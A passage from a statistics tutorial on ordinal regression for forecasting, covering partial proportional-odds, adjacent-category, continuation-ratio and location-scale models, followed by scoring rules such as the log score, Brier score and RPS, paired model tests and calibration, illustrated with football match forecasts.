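Even a severe violation in one predictor can have little effect on the estimated slope of another. Harrell simulated trials with a true treatment slope of −1.0 and a second predictor, present in half the patients, that broke the assumption badly. It tripled the odds of reaching levels 1, 2 and 3 and cut the odds of reaching levels 4, 5 and 6 to a third. With 50,000 patients, the proportional-odds model estimated the treatment slope as −0.93, and a model that let the second predictor's slope vary across levels estimated it as −0.98. In 1,947 smaller trials of 300 patients each, the average estimates were −0.96 and −1.02, and both models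 detected the treatment effect more than 99% of the time.

Harrell notes that the violation does affect the intercepts, and so the absolute risks. Under the simulation's settings, a patient on treatment A has a true chance of finishing at level 3 of 22% without the second predictor and 64% with it. The predictor's opposite effects largely cancel in a shared slope, so the proportional-odds model would give both patients a chance of about 43%. More data would not help, because the error comes from the form of the model. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, likewise found that proportional-odds models often gave poor risk estimates when the true model was a multinomial logit, even with large data sets.

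## Models that relax the shared slope

A forecaster who finds that a shared slope distorts the probabilities can give the suspect predictor a separate slope at each cutpoint and leave the other predictors alone. This is the partial proportional-odds model, which Peterson and Harrell set out in 1990. If x keeps its shared slope and z does not, the model is

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − βx − γ_k z

In the football example, let z be 1 for a match between two attacking teams and 0 otherwise. With γ_1 = −0.19 and γ_2 = 0.18, the model gives a match between equally rated attacking teams the outcome probabilities 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47, which a shared slope could not produce.

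The generalised ordered logit frees every predictor:

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − β_k x

Williams (2016), in *Understanding and interpreting generalized ordered logit models*, analysed how far 2,123 people in Great Britain agreed that the government should reduce differences in income, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With a shared slope, the estimate for women was 0.096 and not significant. With separate slopes, the estimates were 0.484, 0.304, 0.217 and −0.182 from the lowest cutpoint to the highest. Women's odds of giving any answer above "strongly disagree" were 1.62 times men's, but their odds of strongly agreeing were 0.83 times men's.

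Williams let the slopes of three of the six predictors vary across cutpoints, which took 19 parameters. Sharing all the slopes would take 10, and letting them all vary would take 28. The partial proportional-odds model suits a forecaster whose checks suggest that one or two predictors violate the shared-slope assumption. The generalised ordered logit requires enough data to estimate every slope at every cutpoint.

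### Crossing lines

Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Suppose the fitted equations are

logit P(Y ≥ 2) = 1 + 0.2x

logit P(Y ≥ 3) = −0.5 + 0.8x

In the usual notation, the cutpoints are −1 and 0.5 and the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. At x = 0, the chance of category 2 or higher is 0.731 and the chance of category 3 is 0.378, which leaves 0.354 for the middle category. The two chances are equal at x = 2.5, so the middle category's probability there is zero. At x = 4, they are 0.858 and 0.937, so the middle category has a probability of −0.079.

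Whether this matters depends on the values the predictor x can take. *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014) distinguishes three cases. If x can be any number, the lines have to be parallel. If x can only be positive, the lines can spread apart as x increases from zero. If x has lower and upper limits, their slopes can differ as long as the lines do not meet between those limits.

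Letting the slope of a yes/no predictor vary between cutpoints is therefore fairly safe. In the football example, the logits at the two cutpoints are 1.2 apart for defensive teams and 0.83 apart for attacking ones, whatever the rating lead, because the lead has a shared slope. Letting the lead's slope vary too would be riskier. Tutz and Berger (2020) point out in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* that a model can fit its data without trouble and still give negative probabilities for a future case with more extreme predictors.

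One remedy is to enforce the ordering during fitting. *Bayesian Model Choice in Cumulative Link Ordinal Regression Models* (2015) does this with a prior for each cutpoint that rules out values too close to the cutpoint below. *Bayesian Discrete Conditional Transformation Models* (2022) rewrites the parameters so that every category's probability is positive. Restrictions that cover only the training cases are easier to apply, but Wurm, Rathouz and Hanlon warn in *Regularized Ordinal Regression and the ordinalNet R Package* (2017) that they may fail for new cases.

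Another remedy is to repair the forecast afterwards. Śliwa and Adamczyk (2026), in *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG*, describe a method that sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Roesler, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression*, instead average neighbouring cumulative probabilities that are in the wrong order. They needed a repair because they trained 11 separate classifiers, one for each cutpoint between 12 ranges of days. At x = 4, the two methods give:

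| Repair | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | −0.079 | 0.937 |
| Set to zero and rescale | 0.131 | 0 | 0.869 |
| Average the cumulative probabilities | 0.102 | 0 | 0.898 |

Both repairs produce probabilities that sum to one, but they give the middle category zero probability. If that category occurs, the log score is infinitely bad. A forecaster who sees many repaired forecasts should change the model.

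### An objection to freeing the slopes

Walker (2016), in *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models*, argues that separate slopes have a more basic problem than crossing lines. He proves that only shared slopes are consistent with the hidden-quantity account, in which the cutpoints divide a single scale and the noise has the same distribution everywhere on it. With separate slopes, each match would have a different hidden value for each slope. For some amounts of noise, two of these values would fall on opposite sides of the same cutpoint, and the result would be undefined.

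This is a good reason not to interpret separate slopes as effects on one hidden quantity. It matters less for forecasting, because the same equations also describe cutpoints that move with the predictors, which Walker accepts as a solution. The forecasts are valid as long as the cumulative probabilities stay in order. Walker's simulation uses a design from Peterson and Harrell with four categories and five yes/no predictors, one of which has a different slope at one cutpoint. The true model in that design keeps the cumulative probabilities in order, since it gives every category a positive probability for all 32 combinations of the predictors.

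### Comparing neighbouring categories

A forecaster can avoid crossing altogether by leaving the cumulative family. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, describe two other main classes of ordinal model. One is the adjacent-category model, which compares each category with the next:

ln[P(Y = k + 1)/P(Y = k)] = α_k + βx

Adding these equations from the bottom category upwards gives a multinomial logit with slopes of 0, β, 2β and so on, so the shared slope forces the multinomial slopes to be evenly spaced. Giving each pair of neighbouring categories its own slope removes that restriction and produces exactly the multinomial logit, as Edlinger and colleagues note. According to *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021), the probabilities are valid for any parameter values, with shared or separate slopes.

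To compare the adjacent-category and proportional-odds models, take α_1 = −0.013 and α_2 = 0.400, which reproduce the earlier forecast for equal ratings, and let β = 0.4:

| Rating lead | Model | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Proportional-odds | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.711 |
| 200 | Adjacent-category | 0.095 | 0.209 | 0.695 |
| 400 | Proportional-odds | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.891 |
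| 400 | Adjacent-category | 0.024 | 0.116 | 0.860 |

The models differ most in how they divide an underdog's chance of avoiding defeat between a draw and a win. In the proportional-odds model, a draw is at most e^1.2 − 1 = 2.32 times as likely as an away win, however strong the home team is. In the adjacent-category model, that ratio is 4.9 at a lead of 400 points and keeps rising as the lead grows. Results from past mismatches could show which model estimates this ratio better.

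The adjacent-category model also has a practical advantage for ratings, because the gradient of its log-likelihood depends on the difference between the actual category number and the expected one. Elo ratings change in the same way, by a multiple of the actual score minus the expected score. *G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) uses this similarity to extend Elo to margins of victory, with five categories from a strong away win to a strong home win. Szczecinski also points out that the ordinary Elo rule implicitly assumes a draw frequency of 50%, which is far too high for most sports.

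Soenning writes in *Ordered regression models*, his teaching notes, that adjacent-category and cumulative models usually fit equally well. Soenning recommends the adjacent-category model when the researcher chose cases by their outcome, as in a medical study that recruits extra patients with a rare condition. A forecaster who uses such data still has to adjust the intercepts to the outcome frequencies in the real population.

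### Outcomes reached in stages

The continuation-ratio model, also called the sequential model, suits outcomes that cases can reach only by passing through the earlier categories. It models the chance of going further among the cases that have got as far as category k:

logit P(Y > k | Y ≥ k) = α_k + βx

A football team in a cup semi-final can lose the semi-final, lose the final or win the cup. Suppose its chance of winning the semi-final is 0.646 and its chance of winning the final, if it gets there, is 0.550. Its chance of losing the semi-final is then 0.354, its chance of losing the final is 0.646 × 0.450 = 0.291, and its chance of winning the cup is 0.646 × 0.550 = 0.355.

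Multiplying chances in this way can never give a negative probability, so the slopes can differ freely between stages. If they all differ, a forecaster can fit an ordinary binary logistic regression to each stage, using only the cases that reached it. If few cases reach the last stages, the slope estimates for those stages will be imprecise.

Unlike the proportional-odds model, this model generally gives different forecasts if the analyst reverses the categories, so the outcome needs a real starting point. Soenning also warns that cases that reach late stages may differ in unrecorded ways from those that dropped out. A change in slope between stages may therefore not reflect a change in the predictor's effect. This is a serious problem for explaining outcomes but a smaller one for forecasting them, provided future cases pass through the stages in the same way.

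For some outcomes, both the continuation-ratio model and the cumulative model give a sensible account of how the categories arise. *Bayesian Ordinal Analysis of Cereal Growth Stage Data from Oat Trials* (2026) uses the continuation-ratio model because a plant must reach one stage before it can advance to the next. But it also describes the cumulative model's hidden quantity as a plant's developmental age, which plausibly reflects the heat it has accumulated. The study kept the continuation-ratio model regardless of the cross-validation results. A forecaster has less reason to do that, since the aim is accurate probabilities.

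The choice disappears with the complementary log-log link. *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (2025) shows that the two models then coincide. Under the cumulative model with this link, P(Y > k) = exp(−e^(θ_k − βx)). Dividing by P(Y > k − 1) gives the chance of going beyond category k for a case that has reached it:

exp[−(e^θ_k − e^θ_{k−1})e^(−βx)]

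This is a continuation-ratio model with the same β and different intercepts.

### Three meanings of "proportional odds"

Authors use "proportional odds" for shared slopes in all three families, but each family defines the odds differently. The cumulative model compares all categories above a cutpoint with all those below it. The adjacent-category model compares one category with the next. The continuation-ratio model compares going further with stopping, among cases that have reached a given category.

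The same slope therefore produces different forecasts. Starting from the probabilities for equally rated teams, a 100-point lead with β = 0.6 multiplies the relevant odds by 1.82 in each family:

| Family | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings, all families | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.426 |
| Cumulative | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.574 |
| Continuation-ratio | 0.182 | 0.220 | 0.598 |
| Adjacent-category | 0.130 | 0.234 | 0.636 |

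A slope estimated in one family gives wrong results in another family's formula. Each family makes a different assumption about the data, so evidence against shared slopes in the cumulative model doesn't rule them out in the other two.

### The stereotype model

Anderson proposed the stereotype model in 1984 for outcomes that someone judges, as opposed to measurements cut into ranges. Anderson's example, which Walker quotes, is a doctor's rating of pain relief, from "worse" to "complete relief". The doctor may combine the severity of the pain, its type and how much it disables the patient, so the ratings may not lie along one scale. The model is

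ln[P(Y = k)/P(Y = 1)] = a_k + φ_k βx

Each predictor has one slope, and each category has a score φ_k that multiplies all the slopes. The bottom category's score is 0, the next one's is 1 by convention, and the rest are estimated from the data. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on give the adjacent-category model. If two categories have equal scores, the predictors do not help distinguish them. If the scores are out of order, the predictors do not support the order the analyst assumed.

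This makes the model useful when the order or spacing of the categories is in doubt. It is less useful when one predictor shifts probability between categories in a different pattern from the rest, because all predictors share the same scores. In football, for example, a single set of scores cannot represent both the effect of a larger rating lead, which moves probability from away wins through draws to home wins, and the effect of attacking play, which moves it from draws to wins for either side.

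### Letting a predictor change the spread

Tutz and Berger recommend a cheaper way to represent predictors that push outcomes towards the middle or the extremes. Their location-shift model gives such a predictor two parameters, however many categories there are. With the signs used here, it is

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − βx + (k − K/2)αz

The location part, βx, works as before. A positive α moves neighbouring cutpoints apart as z increases, which makes the middle categories more likely, and a negative α moves them closer together. The same predictor can appear as both x and z. For attacking teams, the separate slopes of −0.19 and 0.18 correspond to a location effect of almost zero and α = −0.37, which narrows the gap between the cutpoints from 1.2 to 0.83. With three categories, the two parameters replace only two slopes, so the model is no smaller, but with ten categories they replace nine.

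Tutz and Berger tested the location-shift model on a survey of 2,225 people in and around Naples, who rated how safe they felt in the streets on a ten-point scale. The predictors were age, gender, place of residence and education. The deviance was 9,949 with shared slopes (18 parameters), 9,900 with the location-shift model (27 parameters) and 9,826 with all slopes free (90 parameters). The AIC values are 9,985, 9,954 and 10,006, so the location-shift model is the best of the three by AIC. The lines in a location-shift model can still cross, because α changes the gaps by a fixed amount for each unit of z.

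The location-scale model avoids this by changing the amount of noise:

logit P(Y ≤ k) = (θ_k − βx)/e^(ζz)

R-universe's *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* describes location effects as additive and scale effects as multiplicative. Scale effects divide by a positive number, which cannot change the order of the cumulative probabilities, so every forecast is valid. However, the log-likelihood may have more than one peak.

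The two models can disagree about favourites. For a home team with a 200-point lead in a match between attacking teams, the forecasts are as follows, if attacking play increases the spread by 25% in the location-scale model:

| Effect of attacking play | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.711 |
| Location-shift | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.746 |
| Location-scale | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.673 |

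In the location-shift model, attacking play makes a draw less likely and a win for either team more likely. In the location-scale model, attacking play makes the result depend more on luck, so the favourite's chance of winning falls. The location-scale model is the better first choice for a forecaster who believes that open matches produce more upsets.

### The cost in parameters

With K categories and Q predictors, the models need these numbers of parameters:

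| Model | Parameters | With K = 5, Q = 10 | Negative probabilities possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-odds | K − 1 + Q | 14 | No |
| Partial, m predictors freed | K − 1 + Q + m(K − 2) | 17 if m = 1 | Yes |
| Generalised ordered logit | (K − 1)(Q + 1) | 44 | Yes |
| Adjacent-category or continuation-ratio, shared slopes | K − 1 + Q | 14 | No |
| Adjacent-category or continuation-ratio, separate slopes | (K − 1)(Q + 1) | 44 | No |
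| Stereotype | 2K − 3 + Q | 17 | No |
| Location-shift, all predictors | K − 1 + 2Q | 24 | Yes |
| Location-scale, all predictors | K − 1 + 2Q | 24 | No |

### Shrinking separate slopes towards a shared one

A forecaster does not have to choose between one slope and K − 1 unrelated slopes. Wurm and colleagues write each slope as a shared part plus a deviation, β_k = β + δ_k, and maximise

ℓ/N − λ[ρ pen(β) + Σ_k pen(δ_k)], where pen(b) = a|b| + (1 − a)b²/2

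Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, N is the number of cases and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number ρ controls how heavily the penalty falls on the shared part, and a lies between 0 and 1. The absolute values can make a deviation exactly zero, so a predictor whose slopes hardly vary ends up with a shared slope. Wurm and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which replaces a series of tests on individual predictors with a single choice based on forecasts.

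The R package *serp* penalises differences between neighbouring slopes instead. For one predictor, it subtracts λΣ(β_{k+1} − β_k)² from the log-likelihood. When λ is zero the slopes are free to differ, and as λ grows they approach a common value. In the kindergarten study described earlier, the last two slopes for reading to a child are 0.60 and 2.00. Their squared difference is 1.96, out of a total of 2.03 for all neighbouring pairs, so the penalty would act mainly on the poorly supported slope of 2.00.

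A Bayesian prior has a similar effect, and the model moves towards separate slopes only as evidence for them accumulates. Suppose the estimated slopes in Harrell's earlier example with three outcomes differ by 0.37, and the prior for the difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The prior shrinks the difference to about 0.17 with 100 people in each group, but leaves it at 0.37 with 20,000 in each.

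Shrinkage makes crossing less likely but does not prevent it in the cumulative family. Forecasters still need to check the probabilities for extreme cases.

### A wrong straight line

Sometimes the shared slope is right and the straight line is wrong. An extra 100 rating points might matter less when the home team is already far ahead, at both cutpoints equally. The model then needs a curve f(x) in place of βx:

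logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − f(x)

Unequal slopes and a curved effect of x are easy to confuse. In the football example, the chance of an away win is one half when the home team trails by 150 points, and the chance of a home win is one half when it leads by 50. Matches near these even points provide the most information about the slope in each binary regression. If the true curve flattens as x rises, the regression for avoiding defeat will tend to have a steeper slope than the regression for a home win, even though both outcomes follow the same curve. It is therefore better to try a curve before letting the slopes differ.

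A common choice is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. *Penalty parameter selection and asymmetry corrections to Laplace approximations in Bayesian P-splines* (2022) describes an additive proportional-odds model with a separate smooth curve for each predictor and a penalty on excessive bending. The number of parameters depends on how many pieces each curve has, but each curve is shared across all cutpoints.

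A curve cannot help with attacking play, which is either present or absent. That effect needs separate slopes or a change in spread.

### Trees and neural networks with cutpoints

Additive curves still miss interactions unless the forecaster adds them. A more flexible method can replace the whole linear predictor with a score g(x) and keep the cutpoints. *OGBoost* (Sharabiani, Bottle and Mahani, 2025) does this with gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small models, usually decision trees.

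Their program starts with g(x) = 0 and sets the cutpoints to match the overall frequencies of the outcomes. It then calculates the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each case's score. With the logit link, this gradient is P(Y < y) − P(Y > y), as in the earlier fit of β. If the current probabilities of an away win, a draw and a home win are 0.289, 0.285 and 0.426, the gradient is −0.711 for a match that ended in an away win, −0.137 for a draw and 0.574 for a home win. The program fits a tree to these gradients and adds a fraction of the tree's predictions to g(x). It then adjusts the cutpoints, keeping them in order, and repeats the process from the gradient calculation.

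OGBoost ranked wines better than a linear ordered probit on red wine quality data, with a concordance of 0.822 against 0.796. Concordance depends only on the order of the scores, so this comparison does not show whether the category probabilities were accurate.

The same approach works for neural networks with a cumulative output layer. The network produces one score, which replaces βx in the usual formula for the category probabilities. Training adjusts the network and the cutpoints together to maximise the log-likelihood. Śliwa and Adamczyk use such a layer to predict monsters' levels in a role-playing game from the monsters' statistics.

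In *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) attach an ordered logit output layer to BERT, a language model, to predict the difficulty of exam questions. Their model, OrderedLogitNN, keeps the cutpoints in order as polr does, by estimating the logarithms of the gaps between them, but it fixes the first cutpoint at 0. In the football example, the cutpoints would be 0 and 1.2, and the network would add 0.9 to every score to compensate. Thuy and colleagues train the cutpoints at 100 times the learning rate of the rest of the network to help training converge.

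The CORN and CONDOR output layers estimate the chance of passing each cutpoint among cases that passed the one before, so they are continuation-ratio models with separate slopes. OR-NN has a separate output for each cumulative probability, and these probabilities can cross. CORAL, like OrderedLogitNN, has one shared score and several cutpoints, but it is trained on the sum of the errors from the separate two-way splits.

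Thuy and colleagues found that CORAL did much worse than OrderedLogitNN in their experiments, and they suggest that CORAL's shared weights limit what the network can learn. That explanation is doubtful, because OrderedLogitNN has the same restriction. On one of the two data sets, CORAL predicted only the lowest and highest levels, which suggests that its training failed.

Replacing the linear model score with a flexible one, such as a neural network's output, removes the assumption of linearity but keeps the other assumptions of the proportional-odds model. Two matches with the same model score still get the same three probabilities, even if one is between attacking teams and the other between defensive ones. Any two forecasts are still stochastically ordered, and with cutpoints 1.2 apart, no network can give a draw a probability above 0.291. Adding a second output for the logarithm of the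 spread, as in the location-scale model, would allow different forecasts for matches with the same model score while keeping every probability positive.

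## Scoring and calibrating ordered forecasts

The models described so far can give different probabilities for the same match, so a forecaster chooses between them by comparing how well they forecast out of sample. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its result into a number, and a model's average score over many matches measures how good its forecasts are. In the forms used here, lower scores are better.

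### Three scores for the same forecast

Let p_k be the forecast probability of category k, and y the category that occurred. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual result:

Log score = −ln p_y

The Brier score compares every probability with what happened. If o_k is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others,

Brier score = Σ_k (p_k − o_k)²

The ranked probability score (RPS) makes the same comparison with cumulative probabilities. Let P_k be the forecast cumulative probability of category k, and let O_k be 1 if the result fell in category k or below and 0 if it did not. Then

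RPS = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_k (P_k − O_k)², for k = 1, …, K − 1

Some authors leave out the division by K − 1, which doubles the RPS of a football forecast.

Suppose that the home team wins a match for which two forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecast | Away win | Draw | Home win | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.26 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.26 | 0.125 |

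The log scores are equal because both forecasts gave the home win 0.6. The Brier scores are equal because both forecasts split the remaining 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.3, and the Brier score treats the categories as interchangeable labels, as *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains. The RPS depends on the order of the categories. At the upper cutpoint, both forecasts gave 0.4 to "no home win", an error of 0.4² = 0.16. At the lower cutpoint, A gave 0.1 to an away win and B gave 0.3, so their errors are 0.01 and 0.09. Averaging over the two cutpoints gives an RPS of 0.085 for A and 0.125 for B.

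Published scores with the same name are not always comparable. For example, *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) reports a "log loss" that averages three yes/no log scores, one for each result. Forecast A would score 0.324 by this method instead of 0.511.

The RPS also depends heavily on which result occurred. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an introduction to prediction tournaments, uses a forecast of one third for each result as its baseline. That forecast's log score is always 1.099, but its RPS is 0.278 after a win for either side and 0.111 after a draw. A league with many draws therefore tends to produce a low average RPS, so forecasters should compare models on the same matches.

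### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus describes a simple rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher is better. If forecast A's probabilities are true, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.46 under this rule, while one who claims that a home win is certain expects 0.60.

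The log score, the Brier score and the RPS are all strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. To see why, let π_k be the true probability of category k and Π_k the true cumulative probability. On average, a forecast scores worse than the true probabilities by

- Σ_k π_k ln(π_k/p_k) for the log score
- Σ_k (p_k − π_k)² for the Brier score
- [1/(K − 1)] Σ_k (P_k − Π_k)² for the RPS

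Each of these is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The first two do not use the order of the categories, so a score can reward forecasting the true probabilities without using the order.

Now suppose forecast B's probabilities are the true ones. A has the better RPS after a home win (0.085 against 0.125) and after a draw (0.185 against 0.225), which together make up 70% of matches. After an away win, A's RPS is 0.585 and B's is 0.425. Over many matches, the RPS averages 0.245 for A and 0.225 for B, so B has the better average despite scoring worse in most matches.

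### The dispute over distance

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score (RPS) in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories. It became popular in football research after *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) argued that a score must account for the distance between results. If the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal to draw and two to win. Constantinou and Fenton therefore reasoned that, after a home win, a forecast should lose more for probability placed on an away win than on a draw.

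Constantinou and Fenton found nine earlier studies that used an explicit scoring rule for football forecasts, and none used the RPS. They then made up five pairs of forecasts, each pair with a result, and judged which forecast in each pair was better. Of the scores they tried, only the RPS gave the better score to the forecast they had chosen in all five pairs. Forecasts A and B above are their fourth pair.

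Constantinou and Fenton's fifth pair of forecasts is the most controversial. The first forecast gives 0.50 to a home win, 0.45 to a draw and 0.05 to an away win, and the second gives 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. The home team wins. The log and Brier scores are better for the second forecast, which gave the actual result a higher probability, but the RPS is better for the first (0.126 against 0.163). Constantinou and Fenton defend this ranking with the example of a gambler who bets that the home team will not lose, a bet with a 95% chance of winning under the first forecast and 65% under the second.

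In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) objects that one result cannot show which forecast was better. In Constantinou and Fenton's first pair of forecasts, one gives a home win a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.9, with 0.1 for a draw. If the true chance of a home win is 0.9, the second forecast is perfect, even though the first will get a better score nine times out of ten. Wheatcroft also argues that a gambler interested only in whether the home team avoids defeat should score the forecasts of that event separately.

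Wheatcroft then compared the scores by simulation, using bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches. The true probabilities for each simulated match came from the odds for a real match. A perfect forecaster gave those probabilities, and a rival gave the probabilities from another match with similar odds. The log score identified the perfect forecaster more often than the Brier score or the RPS did. The Brier score also did better than the RPS when the rival's probabilities were very close to the true ones.

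The log score should do well in this test because the forecaster with the better total log score is the one whose probabilities gave the results the higher likelihood. In theory, if one of two equally plausible forecasters is exactly right, choosing the one with the higher likelihood is correct at least as often as any other method that uses the same forecasts and results. The simulations show how large the log score's advantage is.

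In practice, every model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are worse. Wheatcroft leaves most of that question to future work. His strongest argument is therefore the one against judging forecasts by single results. It removes Constantinou and Fenton's main evidence, but it does not show that users should ignore the distance between outcome categories.

In football, the review *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) says the value of distance is still debated and advises choosing a score that suits the purpose of the forecast. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites both sides and reports both scores. Outside football, Tichy's *Reply to the Commentaries* (2024) argues for the RPS in applied forecasting, but it responds to critics other than Wheatcroft.

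### When the choice of score changes a ranking

All three scores rank a perfect forecast first in the long run, but they can disagree about two imperfect ones. Suppose the true probabilities are those of the running example for equally rated teams. One forecaster moves 0.10 from the draw to the home win, and another moves 0.08 from the away win to the home win. The last three columns show how much worse than the perfect forecast each one scores on average:

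| Forecast | Away win | Draw | Home win | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.426 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too few draws | 0.289 | 0.185 | 0.526 | 0.033 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 |
| Too few away wins | 0.209 | 0.285 | 0.506 | 0.020 | 0.0128 | 0.0064 |

The forecast with too few draws has worse log and Brier scores because it moved more probability, while the forecast with too few away wins has a worse RPS because its error affects both cutpoints. These scores are long-run averages, so more data would not settle the disagreement. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites 2013 work by Merkle and Steyvers, which found that changing the score can reorder competing models.

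The scores also differ in how heavily they penalize errors in small probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains this by considering decisions to act when a probability passes a threshold c. The Brier score for a yes/no event weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives them weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 101 at 0.01. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true chance of 3% therefore worsens the expected log score about 16 times as much as forecasting 48% for an event with a true chance of 50%. The two errors worsen the expected squared error, and so the RPS, by the same amount.

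The log score is a sensible default when users need the probability of each category, especially if rare results matter. The RPS suits users whose decisions depend on the cutpoints, such as a hospital that acts when a patient's chance of a severe outcome is high enough. If one cutpoint matters more than the others, the forecaster can give its term in the RPS more weight. The weighted score is still proper because each term is a proper score for a two-way split. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes more general ways of weighting scores towards the outcomes that matter most.

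Weights can also represent known distances between categories. *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction* uses a version of the RPS that weights each cutpoint in proportion to the gap between neighbouring categories. Its cloud cover values are 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and so on up to 1, so confusing a clear sky (0) with 0.1 is penalized less than confusing 0.1 with 0.25. For categories that do not form a single line, *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs proper scores from a network of relationships between them.

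### Ordered questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms often ask about a number, such as next month's inflation rate, and offer ranges as answers. Metaculus uses the log score for multiple-choice questions, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting probability on a range next to the correct one. Good Judgment Open has a separate rule for ordered answers. The rule splits the answers in two at each cutpoint and averages the Brier scores of the splits, which gives twice the RPS defined above. Forecasts A and B would tie under the log score but not under Good Judgment Open's rule.

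Even when each forecast is scored with a proper rule, a tournament can reward forecasters for misreporting their probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) conclude in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule as a whole is not proper. They also note that Metaculus tournaments pay only the top few places. A forecaster who needs to finish near the top may do better by exaggerating probabilities, because this makes both very good and very bad total scores more likely.

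### Testing a difference between two models

A small difference in average score may be due to luck. To check this, the forecaster subtracts one model's score from the other's for each match and divides the average difference by its standard error. Pairing the scores matters because an upset gives both models a bad score.

For example, suppose two models' average RPS differs by 0.001 over 2,660 matches, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The paired standard error is 0.00055, so the difference is 1.8 standard errors. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.0055 and make the difference look negligible. Even with pairing, such a difference would reach two standard errors only after about 3,200 matches, or more than eight Premier League seasons.

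The Diebold–Mariano test is a paired test whose standard error can allow for correlation between forecasts made close together in time. Such correlation is likely in football, because a wrong team rating will cause similar errors for several weeks. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, used Diebold–Mariano tests to compare a simple and a more complex model for this video game. On their main test data, the average RPS was 0.2261 for the simple model and 0.2274 for the complex one, and the difference was not significant. They chose the simple model for its simplicity, which is the right reason because a non-significant test does not show that two models are equally accurate.

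Another option is the paired bootstrap. The forecaster draws matches at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores for each match together, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) did this for 2,660 matches in Italy's Serie A. The paper chose all the models' settings on earlier seasons and scored the test seasons only once, so it could not pick the settings that happened to do best in the test.

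If a match produces many forecasts, the bootstrap must resample whole matches. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* forecasts the result at every minute, and the errors at minutes 30 and 31 of a match are almost the same. A season of 380 matches with 90 forecasts each gives 34,200 scores. In the extreme case where all the errors within a match are identical, only 380 of those scores are independent, and treating them all as independent would make the standard error about 9.5 times too small.

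When testing many subgroups, some differences will look significant by chance. Guan and Tung compared their model with the prediction market Polymarket in several leagues and events, and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only the market's lead at the world championship remained significant.

### Calibration by category and by cutpoint

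An average score does not show what is wrong with the forecasts. Calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events occur, is more specific. For example, about 30% of the matches given a 30% chance of a draw should be draws.

A forecaster can check calibration for each category or for each cutpoint. Edlinger and colleagues recommend choosing according to how people will use the forecasts. Calibration by category matters more when each category leads to a different treatment, while calibration at a cutpoint matters more when a doctor acts once the chance of category k or above passes a threshold. Small errors at the cutpoints can produce larger relative errors in the middle categories. At a 200-point lead, the example's cumulative probabilities are 0.109 and 0.289. Errors of 0.03 in opposite directions would be modest for either, but would change the 0.18 chance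 of a draw by 0.06, or a third.

A common check fits a binary logistic regression to new data, with the logit of the forecast probability as the only predictor:

logit P(event occurs) = a + b × logit(forecast probability)

Calibration can be checked by fitting logit(p) = a + b × logit(f), where f is the forecast probability of an event and p is its actual probability. The event can be a category, such as a draw, or everything above a cutpoint, such as avoiding defeat. The calibration slope, b, should be 1. Forecasts are too extreme if it is below 1, as it usually is after overfitting, and too cautious if it is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, events with a forecast of 90% happen 85% of the time. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. If it is 0.2 for draws, a draw forecast at 25% happens about 29% of the time.

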